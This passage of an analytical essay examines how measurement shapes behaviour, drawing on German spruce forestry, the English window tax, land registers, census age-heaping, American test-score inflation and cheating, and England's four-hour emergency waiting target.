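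Most of Germany lies outside that range. Spruce would naturally grow there mainly in cool, wet mountains. Foresters planted it far beyond these places, as Liesebach, Rau and König (2010) note in *Fichtenherkunftsversuch von 1962 und IUFRO-Fichtenherkunftsversuch von 1972*, a report on long-running trials of spruce from different origins. Zerbe (1994) describes a type of spruce plantation in north and central Germany that replaced beech woods on acid soils. In the warm lowlands, an ordinary summer is already hard on the tree, so a drought can more easily push it past its limit. The same is true of a single spruce in a mixed lowland wood. This part of the damage comes from planting spruce on unsuitable sites, and mixing species alone would not have prevented it.

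Monoculture adds to the danger by giving the beetles an enormous supply of food in one place. Evans makes this argument and adds that closely spaced trees let pests spread quickly. But he reports that scientists dispute how far monoculture itself is responsible, and that a planted mixture isn't necessarily more stable. A mixture certainly limits the loss, because if half the trees are beech, an outbreak that kills every spruce leaves the other half alive.

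The inventory's total can't be divided among these causes without comparing pure and mixed stands, inside and outside the natural range, under the same drought. Drought and beetles explain the timing of the losses, but their scale is probably due mostly to how much spruce earlier foresters had planted in places too warm and dry for it.

Many of those foresters worked long after Hartig and Cotta. A spruce that died in 2018 at age eighty started growing in 1938, when warnings about pure spruce stands were already half a century old.

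### The foresters who objected

In the 1980s the historian Joachim Radkau questioned whether the eighteenth-century wood shortage had been as general as officials claimed. He argued that many of the complaints came from governments and large users of wood, such as ironworks, which stood to gain from tighter control of the forests. Other historians have argued that the shortage was real, at least in some regions. The answer affects how we judge the plantations. Villagers gave up grazing and firewood for them, and the benefit was much smaller if the shortage was mostly local or exaggerated than if the plantations relieved a real crisis.

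Richard Hölzl, in his work on the history of German forestry, also emphasises conflict over who could use the woods. The treasury considered a forest sustainable if it yielded timber indefinitely, while a household that used leaves for its cow's bedding needed the forest to keep supplying those. *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures* (Jönsson, 2024) cites Hölzl for the finding that foresters were warning of disease and impoverished soil under German monocultures by the 1880s, some eighty years before Plochmann's report.

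Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, argued at length for mixed forest in an 1886 book. He wanted foresters to combine species and let the forest reseed itself. Scott mentions him only in an endnote, under the name "Geyer", where he says that Germany exported the opposing school's methods because the first spruce crop had been profitable. That is a reasonable explanation of why Gayer lost, but it also means that German scientific forestry had critics within it.

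After the First World War some foresters went further and promoted the *Dauerwald*, or permanent forest, in which they would fell selected trees and never clear a whole stand. Its best-known advocate, Alfred Möller, expected it to produce more timber as well. Wiedemann, who had warned about Saxon spruce, thought that enthusiasts for mixed stands were claiming more than the evidence supported.

Jönsson's main subject is Henrik Hesselman (1874–1943), who spent his career at Sweden's state institute for forestry research and eventually directed it. Hesselman wanted the largest possible yields, had close ties to the timber industry and helped to set up a national forest inventory. He thought monoculture irrational, although Scott's account implies that such a man would favour it. He mocked a "mathematical" forestry that produced "trees standing like soldiers in straight lines", and called the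 pure conifer stands on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations". He argued that beech leaves improved the humus under conifers and helped the soil to release nitrogen.

Hesselman did accept some uniform methods. He recommended clear-felling in the boreal parts of Sweden, the zone of northern conifer forest, where he believed that sunlight on the ground would stimulate the soil bacteria, but not elsewhere. Jönsson concludes that for Hesselman a rational forester began with the particular site and worked upwards. He was one scientist in one country, and others later used his research to justify clear-felling and fertiliser on a large scale. Still, his career shows that someone can want to count a forest without wanting to simplify it.

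### Counting, valuing and planting

The early inventories recorded wood but not soil, which was a serious gap. A forester who worked from them would notice a loss of humus only decades later, when the trees were shorter than expected for their age. But he could notice it then because someone had kept records. Without tables of height and age, foresters would have had no site classes by which to track the decline of spruce, and Wiedemann could hardly have shown that the Saxon stands were declining.

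Better soil records might have changed little for an owner who followed the profit rule. Take again the hectare of spruce felled at 60 years for 2,500, whose bare land is worth 391 by Faustmann's formula at 3 per cent interest. Now suppose the owner knows for certain that every crop after the first will bring in 25 per cent less, or 625 less at each felling. The first reduced harvest is 120 years away, and the value today of all the reductions together is

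$$\frac{625}{1.03^{120}} \times \frac{1}{1 - 1.03^{-60}} \approx 22$$

A permanent loss of a quarter of all later harvests lowers the land's value by less than 6 per cent, to about 369, and the owner still plants the spruce. At 1 per cent interest, the same loss lowers the value by about 15 per cent. Hartig aimed for the greatest constant volume of wood, so he would have had to count the lost harvests in full.

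The planting and clearing did the physical damage. Crews planted spruce on unsuitable ground and removed the underbrush and dead wood that had sheltered birds and fed the soil. German foresters later tried to repair some of the damage by hanging nest boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees and raising ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after. Scott observes that these woods were still planted with a single conifer.

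Scott's best argument for blaming the records as well concerns which methods spread. In 1868 Dietrich Brandis proposed community forests for India alongside the state's timber forests, but British administrators vetoed the community forests. Scott suggests that officials tended to adopt the parts of German forestry that were easiest to read, manage and turn into revenue. If so, the wish for legible woods did harm by favouring one kind of planting over others that foresters already knew about. But in Bengal, according to a study by K. Sivaramakrishnan that Scott cites, accumulating evidence eventually overturned the rule that pure stands of commercial timber do better than mixed ones.

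Germany's current forest inventory is also a state measurement scheme, but it records much more than saleable timber. Crews return to fixed sample points across the country, whoever owns the land, and record standing trees of every species, young growth and dead wood. In 2022 they measured what had happened to the spruce within five years of the previous survey.

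## The window tax and the land register

A British householder could brick up a window in an afternoon and change the tax assessor's count, whereas a German forester waited decades for a wood to grow to match his tables. William III introduced the window tax in England in 1696, when he needed money for a war with France and for replacing the country's clipped coins, and Parliament repealed it in 1851. Local officials recorded the number of windows in each house, and the economists Oates and Schwab (2015) used these records in *The Window Tax* to measure how people responded.

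### Why the assessors counted windows

An earlier tax, from 1662, had charged two shillings for every hearth and stove. Householders resented the "chimney-men" coming into their homes to count hearths, whereas anyone could count windows from the street.

A speaker in the House of Commons explained in 1850 that the window tax had originally aimed at property, using the house as a guide to its occupant's property and the windows as a guide to the value of the house. Adam Smith had already pointed out that this could make poorer people pay more, since a country house that rented for ten pounds might have more windows than a London house that rented for five hundred. Alfred Marshall, writing in 1890, thought windows were a reasonable indicator of how lavishly a household lived. Oates and Schwab note that Smith and Marshall both considered who bore the tax, but neither mentioned that people might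 change the number of windows.

Assessors also had to decide what a window was. In 1848 a Cambridge professor named Scholefield paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar. If a brick fell out and the gap let in light, the occupant might owe tax on that too. In 1850 people were still asking the Chancellor of the Exchequer for a clear definition.

### What a tenth window cost

In 1747 Parliament set new rates. Every house was subject to a flat duty of two shillings, and no further tax was due on a house with nine windows or fewer. In larger houses the occupant also paid for every window, at 6 pence each with 10 to 14 windows, 9 pence with 15 to 19, and a shilling (12 pence) with 20 or more. Oates and Schwab at one point say the top rate applied to houses with "more than 20" windows, but they use 20 as the threshold in their analysis, and that is where the drop in their data occurs.

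Each rate applied to all the windows in the house, so the tenth window brought tax on the other nine as well:

$$10 \times 6 - 0 = 60 \text{ pence} = 5 \text{ shillings}$$

A tenth window added more than 1 per cent of the average annual income to the tax bill, at a time when that income was a little under £20. An eleventh added only another 6 pence. Economists call a jump like the one at the tenth window a notch. Most income taxes avoid notches by charging the higher rate only on the income above each threshold.

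The table compares the tax with the number of windows people had. It covers 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in Ludlow, a market town near the Welsh border.

| Windows | Tax on windows | Cost of the last window | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | nothing | nothing | 4.2% |
| 9 | nothing | nothing | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5s | 5s | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6s 6d | 6d | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7s | 6d | 17.7% |
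| 15 | 11s 3d | 4s 3d | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13s 6d | 9d | 3.4% |
| 19 | 14s 3d | 9d | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20s | 5s 9d | 1.0% |

Forty-three per cent of the houses had exactly 9, 14 or 19 windows, and houses with 14 were eleven times as common as houses with 15. Without the tax, the share of houses should change gradually from one number of windows to the next. Some owners had probably kept to nine windows for decades, because the original tax of 1696 also rose at the tenth window.

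A change in the rates in 1761 gives a second test. Houses with eight or nine windows then had to pay a shilling a window, so an eighth window cost 8 shillings. In 170 houses from Wiltshire and Hampshire between 1761 and 1765, 27.4 per cent had seven windows and 2.9 per cent had eight. In the earlier sample, only 3 per cent had seven. The two samples come from different parts of the country, but local building habits are unlikely to produce a spike at exactly the new limit. According to the historian Dorothy George, when Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, their number in England and Wales fell by nearly two-thirds.

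### Bricks or false returns

Bunching below a threshold shows that people responded, but not whether they changed what was being measured or only the record of it. Scott mentions in a note that in the Florentine tax census of 1427, improbably many people gave an age just under 18, when tax and military duties began, or just over 60, when the head tax ended. French army records show too few men slightly above the minimum height for conscription and too many below it. People can't change their age or height the way they could brick up a window, so these records must be wrong.

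Before 1747, people commonly avoided the window tax by boarding up windows until the collector had gone, or by storing a few sacks of grain in a living room so that it would pass as a storeroom. Assessors also took bribes. The 1747 act set a fine of 20 shillings for every window that an owner reopened without telling the surveyor, at least twenty times the tax on it. Oates and Schwab chose to study the following decade for this reason, and think its records come close to the real number of windows.

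Witnesses also describe real changes to the buildings. In 1848 the president of the Carpenters' Society in London told Parliament that people in nearly every house on Compton Street in Soho had hired him to reduce the number of windows. One Edinburgh apartment building had a whole floor of bedrooms without windows. The day after the prime minister, William Pitt, tripled the rates in 1797, people blocked thousands of windows, and someone chalked "Lighten our darkness we beseech thee, O Pitt!" on the blocked spaces.

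These householders were gaming the tax, since they lowered their window count without becoming any poorer. But unlike the Florentines who lied about their ages, they then had to live in houses with fewer windows.

### The loss beyond the tax

Excess burden is the harm a tax does beyond the money it collects. Suppose a household values its tenth window at 3 shillings a year, but keeping it would cost 5 shillings in tax. The household bricks it up, so the Treasury collects nothing for the window and the household loses light worth 3 shillings.

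Nobody recorded what people would have paid for a window, so Oates and Schwab used a simulation to estimate the tax's excess burden, which is the loss to households beyond the tax they paid. They simulated 1,000 households with different levels of demand for windows. Each household chose how many windows to have, first without a tax and then under a version of the 1747 rates. They adjusted the model until the results roughly matched the real houses. In the simulation, the tax cut the average number of windows per house from 16.2 to 14.1, and the excess burden came to 13.4 per cent of the revenue. About 30 per cent of the households chose 9 or 14 windows because of the tax. Their excess burden equalled 62 per cent of the tax they paid, and those with nine windows paid no tax.

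The overall figure is rough. It depends on how strongly demand responds to price, and Oates and Schwab had no outside evidence to check the value they used. No household in their simulation chose ten windows, but about one in 24 real households had ten, so real people responded less neatly than the simulated ones. The method also counts only what a household would have paid for its own light, so it leaves out the light that tenants lost when a landlord blocked their windows. A landlord could save money this way because the law treated a city tenement as a single house and charged him the tax.

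### Dark houses and disease

Doctors at the time blamed the tax for illness. In 1781 typhus broke out in Carlisle, and the physician John Heysham traced it to a house where six poor families had blocked every window they could spare. He reported 52 deaths. In 1846 medical officers petitioned Parliament to abolish the tax as harmful to health. But the Carlisle house was also crowded, and body lice spread typhus, so crowding is a more likely cause than poor ventilation. A reviewer advised Oates and Schwab to take Heysham's opinion "with a grain of salt", and they reply that many people recognised the harm.

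In France, the Directory, the government of 1795–99, introduced a tax on doors and windows that lasted until 1917. According to Scott, peasants designed and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, which affected the health of the rural population for more than a century. He cites only one page of Eugen Weber's social history *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) and gives no figures for illness or death. *Domiciles*, an encyclopedia article on European housing, notes that people also built few doors and windows because openings let in cold draughts and latches and bolts cost money. These reasons also applied in countries without the tax. The tax probably made some French houses darker, but any estimate of how much illness it caused would be a guess.

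### One owner for each plot

Land was a good thing to tax because a farmer couldn't make a field smaller to avoid the tax, as a householder could by bricking up a window. But officials had to know who should pay for each piece of land, so they compiled a cadastre, or land register. Surveyors mapped and numbered every plot, and clerks recorded an owner for each number. For a Dutch land tax of 1807, all surveyors had to use the same measures and draw their maps at the same scale.

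The map leaves the inside of each plot blank, so officials must add an estimate of what the land produces. Scott reports that in 1785 Austria chose to tax gross income, which officials could work out from the area, the average crop and the average price of grain. This was simpler but less fair than taxing net income. Suppose two farms each harvest grain worth 100 florins, but one spends 30 florins on growing it and the other 60. A tax of 10 florins takes about 14 per cent of what the first farmer has left and 25 per cent of what the second has.

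Customary land rights are hard to record in a register. Scott describes an imaginary village that combines real practices from South-East Asia. One family has the right to grow the main crop on a field, but after the harvest any family may graze animals there or plant a fast-ripening crop. A fruit tree belongs to the family that planted it, but anyone may gather and keep the fallen fruit. Every seven years the village redistributes the fields according to family size. If a clerk registers the field under one name, he records only the right of the family that grows the main crop.

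In Norway, each household on a large shared farm owned a proportion of the farm's value rather than a particular piece of ground. A surveyor could draw the farm's outer boundary, but there were no individual plots to map inside it.

Many modern land registers list co-owners and rights of way. In Napoleonic France, a deputy named Lalouette proposed to collect local customs, classify them and make them law. But practices varied from farm to farm and changed over time. Any written version would have fixed one arrangement, and local notables could have made sure it was the one they preferred. France never adopted the plan. The customs could also be harsh. In a severe famine, Scott's imaginary village would stop feeding wives who had come from elsewhere and had no children yet.

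### How enforcement makes the register true

Once a court accepts only a deed as proof of ownership, a family that has grazed goats on a field for generations without a deed cannot prove its claim. A buyer from the city can purchase the field from the registered owner, fence it and call the police if the goats come back.

Under the "permanent settlement" of 1793 in Bengal, the British made the people who paid the land tax full owners of the land, with rights to sell it and leave it to their heirs. Scott writes that millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary access to the land. The British did this without a cadastral map, as they had not surveyed the individual fields. They needed only a list of taxpayers and courts that treated those taxpayers as owners.

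Surveyors also had to assign land that everyone used and nobody owned, and they generally assigned it to the state.

In Russia, officials tried to rearrange the fields as well. A household might farm ten or fifteen narrow strips scattered around its village, which gave it some of each kind of soil and spread its risks. Reformers before the First World War wanted compact, single-owner farms, and in the village of Novoselok surveyors laid out seventeen. Elsewhere, many peasants registered a compact farm on paper and went on ploughing their strips. When war came, the government still didn't know how much grain it could reasonably demand from each farmer, and its levies ruined some farmers while others hoarded grain. Reformers had also overestimated the advantages of compact farms. Scott cites the historian George Yaney, who found that Mennonite farmers with scattered strips produced just as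 much as those with consolidated land.

People can also use the register for their own purposes. Malaysian law bars Chinese residents from owning certain farmland. A Chinese buyer may therefore register the land in a Malay friend's name and have the friend sign for a loan worth far more than the land, in case the friend ever tries to claim the property.

Elites as well as villagers opposed land registers. In 1679 the French nobility and clergy defeated Colbert's proposal for a national survey because a common register threatened their tax exemptions. Registers also matter to lenders, who need clear titles. Russia's Peasant Bank was under pressure to lend to poor peasants, but they had no fixed plots to offer as security, so it lent to whole villages instead.

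### Measuring legibility by people's ages

To find out whether legible countries are better governed, researchers need a way to measure legibility. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, used the accuracy of the ages people report in a census. They treat accurate ages as a sign of frequent contact with the state. People need to know their exact age to vote or draw a pension, official papers remind them of it, and schools teach them the arithmetic to work it out. In Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s, many people had little use for an exact age until the authorities required proof of it to register a marriage.

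People who don't know their age tend to give a round number, so the census shows too many people aged 30, 35 or 40. Demographers can measure this with the Myers index. If nobody rounded, each final digit would account for about 10 per cent of the population, after a correction for there being more people of 30 than of 39. Suppose that 20 per cent report an age ending in 0, another 20 per cent an age ending in 5, and 7.5 per cent an age ending in each of the other eight digits. The index is half the sum of the differences from 10:

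$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(10 + 10 + 8 \times 2.5) = 20$$

At least a fifth of the people would have to give a different final digit to remove the pattern.

In 2013 the two political scientists used their measure to study civil war, and found that the state's presence mattered independently of economic conditions. In a 2017 article they studied taxation and public goods, using censuses taken around the world since 1960. Countries whose censuses recorded ages more accurately tended to collect more tax and provide more public goods. They argue that a government with good information about its citizens can stop people from using public services without paying for them.

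The relationship could also run the other way. A government that builds schools will have citizens who can work out their ages, even if its records didn't help it build the schools. Lee and Zhang recognise that people also learn numbers in markets, so they remove the part of the measure that a country's income predicts before testing it. They do not remove the effect of state schooling, because they count schooling as contact with the state. That is reasonable for measuring contact, but it makes the link with public services hard to interpret.

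Accurate ages are also an imperfect sign of what a government knows. The Florentines lied about their ages because the state used that information. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) distinguishes the state's ability to collect information from the distortions officials add when reporting it upwards, and both affect a published census.

*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2019) presents a different index, based on what governments do. It covers 85 states from 1789 and records whether they took regular censuses, published statistical yearbooks, kept civil and population registers and had a statistical agency. This removes the problem with schooling, but a rich state can still afford a better census. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) uses cross-national statistics and the histories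 of Argentina and Chile to conclude that information does contribute to a state's ability to tax.

Economic growth could produce much of the same pattern. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of research on tax administration that poor countries typically collect 10 to 15 per cent of national income in tax, and rich ones 30 to 40 per cent. The usual explanation is that employers and banks in rich countries report people's incomes to the tax office. If so, private firms have created most of the records, and the government only has to ask for them.

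### Silver in Mexico and tax notices in Liberia

A sudden change in what a government can observe gives better evidence than a comparison of countries. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) examines one such change in colonial Mexico, where silver refiners adopted a process that used mercury. The Spanish Crown controlled the supply of mercury, so it could estimate a district's silver output from the mercury it sold there. Afterwards, in mining districts, the Crown replaced local intermediaries with its own officials more often than elsewhere and invested more in gathering information.

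*Fiscal Legibility and State Development* explains this as a feedback loop. A ruler who can see what a district produces can check on his agents, which makes direct rule more attractive. Once he rules directly, he has more reason to pay for a census. But the mercury process also made poorer ore worth refining, which gave the Crown more to gain from controlling the mines, regardless of how well it could observe them.

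An experiment can separate such causes by assigning them at random. In *Becoming Legible to the State* (2025), Okunogbe used a new digital property database in Liberia. Some owners received a tax notice with their name and a photograph of their property. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that these notices raised the share who paid from 2 per cent to almost 10 per cent, but only if they also stated the penalties for not paying. In a second experiment, owners behind on their tax became more likely to pay when a notice signalled that the government would probably collect it. The intervention paid for itself within a year, and its effects lasted into the fourth year.

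Random assignment makes it very likely that the notices caused the rise. The experiment also shows that identifying an owner has little effect without a credible threat, much as Bengal's list of taxpayers needed courts to enforce payment. But more than 90 per cent of the owners still didn't pay. The result also concerns only revenue, not whether the government spent the money well or whether the database named the right owner where several people had a claim.

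A better register may not help a central treasury either. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), on the land survey that Napoleon began in France, argues that when politics is unstable, the effects on revenue may stay local. Officials can sometimes do better without a central register. VoxDev's *Tax capacity* reports that city chiefs in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, collected more tax than state agents because they knew more about who could pay. According to the Mexican study, a ruler who relies on such people has to give up some revenue and control to them.

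## Test scores in American schools and waiting times in English hospitals

Teaching to a test is harder to see from outside than a window bricked up to save tax. When a school's test scores rise, the pupils may know more of the subject or may only have practised the test, and the scores look the same either way. To find out which, someone has to retest the pupils with questions the school had no reason to prepare for.

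Doubts about American test scores spread in the late 1980s, when a critic named John Cannell reported that almost every state claimed to be above the national average. This is possible because a test's publisher sets the average by testing a national sample of pupils, and schools may keep using that average for years. Once teachers know the test well, most schools can score above the old average.

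### An audit of one school district

An audit test is a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared the pupils for. An examiner can draw it from the thousands of questions that the usual test leaves out. A much lower score on the audit test than on the usual one suggests score inflation. Researchers now check AI models in a similar way, with newly written questions.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade classes in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the level of an average pupil in the seventh month of third grade, and each 0.1 is a month of schooling.

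| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Published mathematics results dropped sharply in 1987 and then recovered fully. Part of the drop came from the new test's tougher national average. Despite the recovery, third-graders in 1990 were four months behind those of 1986 on the old test. When the researchers put both tests on comparable norms, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. The schools had presumably prepared pupils for the old test in 1986 and for the new one in 1990, so the published results for both years probably overstated how much mathematics the children knew.

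Lack of effort on a test without consequences can't explain the six-month gap. The researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same type, a few weeks after the official one. Their scores differed from the official results by no more than a month. A change in the school population doesn't explain the gap either, because the share of minority pupils in the typical school hardly changed.

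The new test may also have covered different topics, which pupils had really learned at the expense of the old ones, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Koretz and colleagues therefore wrote a third test that matched the new test's content but used other kinds of question, including open-ended ones. They expected these to be harder, so they used results from two other districts to adjust for this. Pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the new test. Much of what they had learned seems to have depended on the form of the question.

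The gap varied widely between schools. One scored more than three years lower in mathematics on the old test than on the new one, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. The reading results were less consistent. Reading scores never recovered after the switch, and by 1990 the median school scored about the same on both tests.

These findings were preliminary and covered one grade in one district, which took part on condition of anonymity. Another district withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared being identified anyway. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, complains that neither the district nor its tests are named. The complaint is fair, since nobody else can repeat the comparison, but it doesn't apply to the next case, where the researchers used published scores from a whole state.

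### The Texas miracle

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions each year, and the next year's questions were very similar.

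*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test taken by a sample of pupils in each state. Its results have no consequences for teachers or pupils. Each child answers only some of a large pool of questions, so the test covers more of the subject than a single exam paper could. To put the two tests on one scale, the researchers used effect sizes, which divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary.

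Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on the national one. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, but only 0.15 on the national one. If the national test shows the true improvement, the share of the white pupils' gain that was score inflation is

$$1 - \frac{0.13}{0.31} \approx 58\%$$

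That calculation assumes the two tests cover the same skills. Texas wrote its test to fit its own curriculum, and pupils could have improved at skills the national test leaves out. Klein and colleagues doubted that reading in Texas could differ so much from reading elsewhere, though they also cited a warning that when two tests diverge, that doesn't prove the national one is right. Low effort on the national test shouldn't matter much, because it would affect the earlier and later scores alike.

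The two tests also gave different results for the gap between white and black pupils. On the national test, the gap in fourth-grade reading was a full standard deviation in 1998 and had widened slightly since 1994. On the state test it was about half as large and shrinking. That gap may have shrunk partly because the state test was so easy that many of the strongest pupils already scored near the top and had little room to improve. Heavier drilling in poor schools could also have narrowed it. An official who relied on the state's figures would have thought Texas was narrowing a gap that had widened slightly on the national test.

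In a separate study, the same researchers tested about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the researchers' three tests generally did well on the other two, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on the researchers' mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.02. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not representative, so the researchers declined to generalise from them.

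The report attracted attention because it came out two weeks before the presidential election of 2000, in which George W. Bush, the governor of Texas, was a candidate. Klein's team worked at RAND, a research organisation where another team had just praised the state's results on the national test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the disagreement. The two reports conflict less than the headlines suggested. Texan pupils did well on the national test compared with similar pupils in other states, and fourth-graders made real progress in mathematics, but the state test could still have exaggerated the improvement.

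### Altered answers in Chicago

Drilling pupils on a familiar kind of question may teach them something, but changing their answers does not. Teachers in Chicago had the opportunity to change answers after the exam, when staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

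The two economists had every answer that pupils in the third to seventh grades gave between 1993 and 2000, and they looked for two signs. One was a large jump in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, because pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. They ranked each class's gain against all others in the same grade and subject, from 0 to 1, and computed

$$\text{score} = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2$$

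where $r_t$ is the rank of this year's gain and $r_{t+1}$ the rank of the next. An average class scores 0.5. A class near the top one year (0.95) and near the bottom the next (0.10) scores about 1.7, out of a maximum of 2.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry will correct the answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers in the middle of the test. Jacob and Levitt also looked for classes that got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

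Either sign can occur by chance, or because a teacher spent months on fractions. Across most classrooms, the two signs were only weakly related. But among the classes with the strangest answers, the proportion with a suspicious jump and fall in scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many such classes there would have been if the weak relationship had continued, and counted the excess as cheating. They had no access to the answer sheets themselves, so they couldn't tell whether a teacher had altered them or given pupils the answers during the test.

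When the researchers altered real answers by computer to test the method, it usually missed moderate cheating. If they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, it flagged the class only 4 per cent of the time. It rarely flagged a simulated good teacher.

In 2002 the Chicago school system let them check the method on real classes. A few weeks after the spring exam, over a hundred classes took another exam under controlled conditions. The table gives the average reading gain since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale. The citywide average was 14.3.

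| Type of class | Gain on the first test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept all of their improvement, which is strong evidence that the method can tell good teaching from fraud. In the middle row, bad teachers had apparently cheated to reach an average result.

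Cheating also responded to incentives. Before 1996 the scores were used mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. Then the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national average in reading, and holding back low-scoring pupils in certain grades. On the strictest definition, teachers cheated in about 1.1 per cent of classes on any one test. Each policy raised that rate by roughly half a percentage point in weak classes, but there was no significant change in strong classes, which neither policy was likely to affect. This is close to what Campbell's law predicts. Teachers cheated less in classes with two grades, where they would have needed two different answer keys.

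### Pupils near the pass mark

Suppose a school needs pupils to score 60, and a teacher has one free hour a week. A pupil on 57 may pass with a little help. An hour with a pupil on 20 or 90 won't change the school's pass rate, because the first will still fail and the second will pass anyway.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examined test scores in Chicago after the 1996 reforms and after No Child Left Behind, the federal law that required states to test pupils every year and act against schools that failed to improve. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers moved their effort towards whichever pupils were close to it. The scores come from the tests that carried the consequences,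 so the gains in the middle may include some inflation, but the weakest pupils' scores didn't rise even on these tests.

Those who cheated seem to have made a similar choice. In an earlier version of their paper, Jacob and Levitt found that cheaters most often altered answers for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the national average, the score that counted for probation.

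A pass mark has this effect because it is a notch, like the tenth window under the window tax. A school that reported its average score instead would get the same credit for raising a pupil from 20 to 23 as from 57 to 60, though it would still have a strong incentive to teach to the test.

### Real gains in mathematics

Accountability did achieve something. Dee and Jacob (2011) looked for its effects on the national assessment, a test that schools had no incentive to drill students for. Every state came under No Child Left Behind at about the same time, so none could serve as an untouched comparison, but the law changed much less in states that already had similar policies. Dee and Jacob therefore asked whether scores rose further above their earlier trend in the states that were new to accountability.

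*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* estimates that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the national range to about the 59th percentile. Both the weakest and the strongest pupils gained, and eighth-graders made some progress. Fourth-grade reading scores did not improve. The method assumes that nothing else affected the two groups of states it compares differently in those years, which is plausible but hard to prove.

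Mathematics is also where Koretz and colleagues found the most inflation. Both findings would make sense if teachers spent more time on mathematics and used some of it to teach material useful only for the test. Children learn most of their mathematics at school but some of their reading at home, so extra teaching, whether good teaching or drilling, may have more effect on mathematics. A gain of 0.23 is worth having, but a state that judged the policy by its own test could easily have believed the gain was twice that size.

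### Four hours in the emergency department

In 2004 England began requiring hospitals to admit, send home or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target later lowered to 95 per cent. According to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, managers could lose their jobs for missing the target. The government had been using such threats across the health service, an approach Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) called "targets and terror".

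Bevan and Hood reported that the share of patients spending more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by the spring of 2004. They also collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance. Others left patients outside in ambulances until the department was confident of treating them in time, because the four hours began only when the patient came in. This didn't help the patients, and it kept the ambulances from answering other calls.

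Ambulance services had their own target of reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, and their staff had "corrected" some of the times. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement in the health service was real, because officials had relied on the hospitals' own figures and done little to check them.

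### What happened to the patients

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) started from the clustering of patients just before four hours. They compared the records with the smooth pattern they would expect without a target, as Oates and Schwab did with houses at nine windows. Suppose that pattern has 100 patients leaving in the last ten minutes before the limit and 90 in the ten minutes after it, but the records show 220 and 30. The hospital has then hurried 120 people out early, 60 who would have left in the ten minutes after the limit and 60 who would have left later.

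By this method's estimate, the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. Doctors also gave those patients more treatment and admitted more of them to a ward. A doctor who can't decide within four hours whether a patient is safe to go home can meet the target by admitting them, so some of the extra admissions were probably unnecessary.

The effect on deaths is harder to analyse. Complicated cases take longer, so patients who leave earlier because of the target are generally sicker than those who would have left at that point anyway. A simple comparison would show more deaths among people who left just before four hours and make the target look dangerous. The economists adjusted for this difference before estimating how many of the affected patients would have died without the target. They concluded that the target cut deaths within a month among these patients by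 14 per cent, for example from 30 in every 1,000 to about 26.

If clerks often falsified departure times, the true reduction in waiting was less than 21 minutes. The mortality result is more trustworthy than the hospitals' record on waiting, because deaths are much harder to falsify and hospitals had no mortality target for these patients that would have encouraged them to try.

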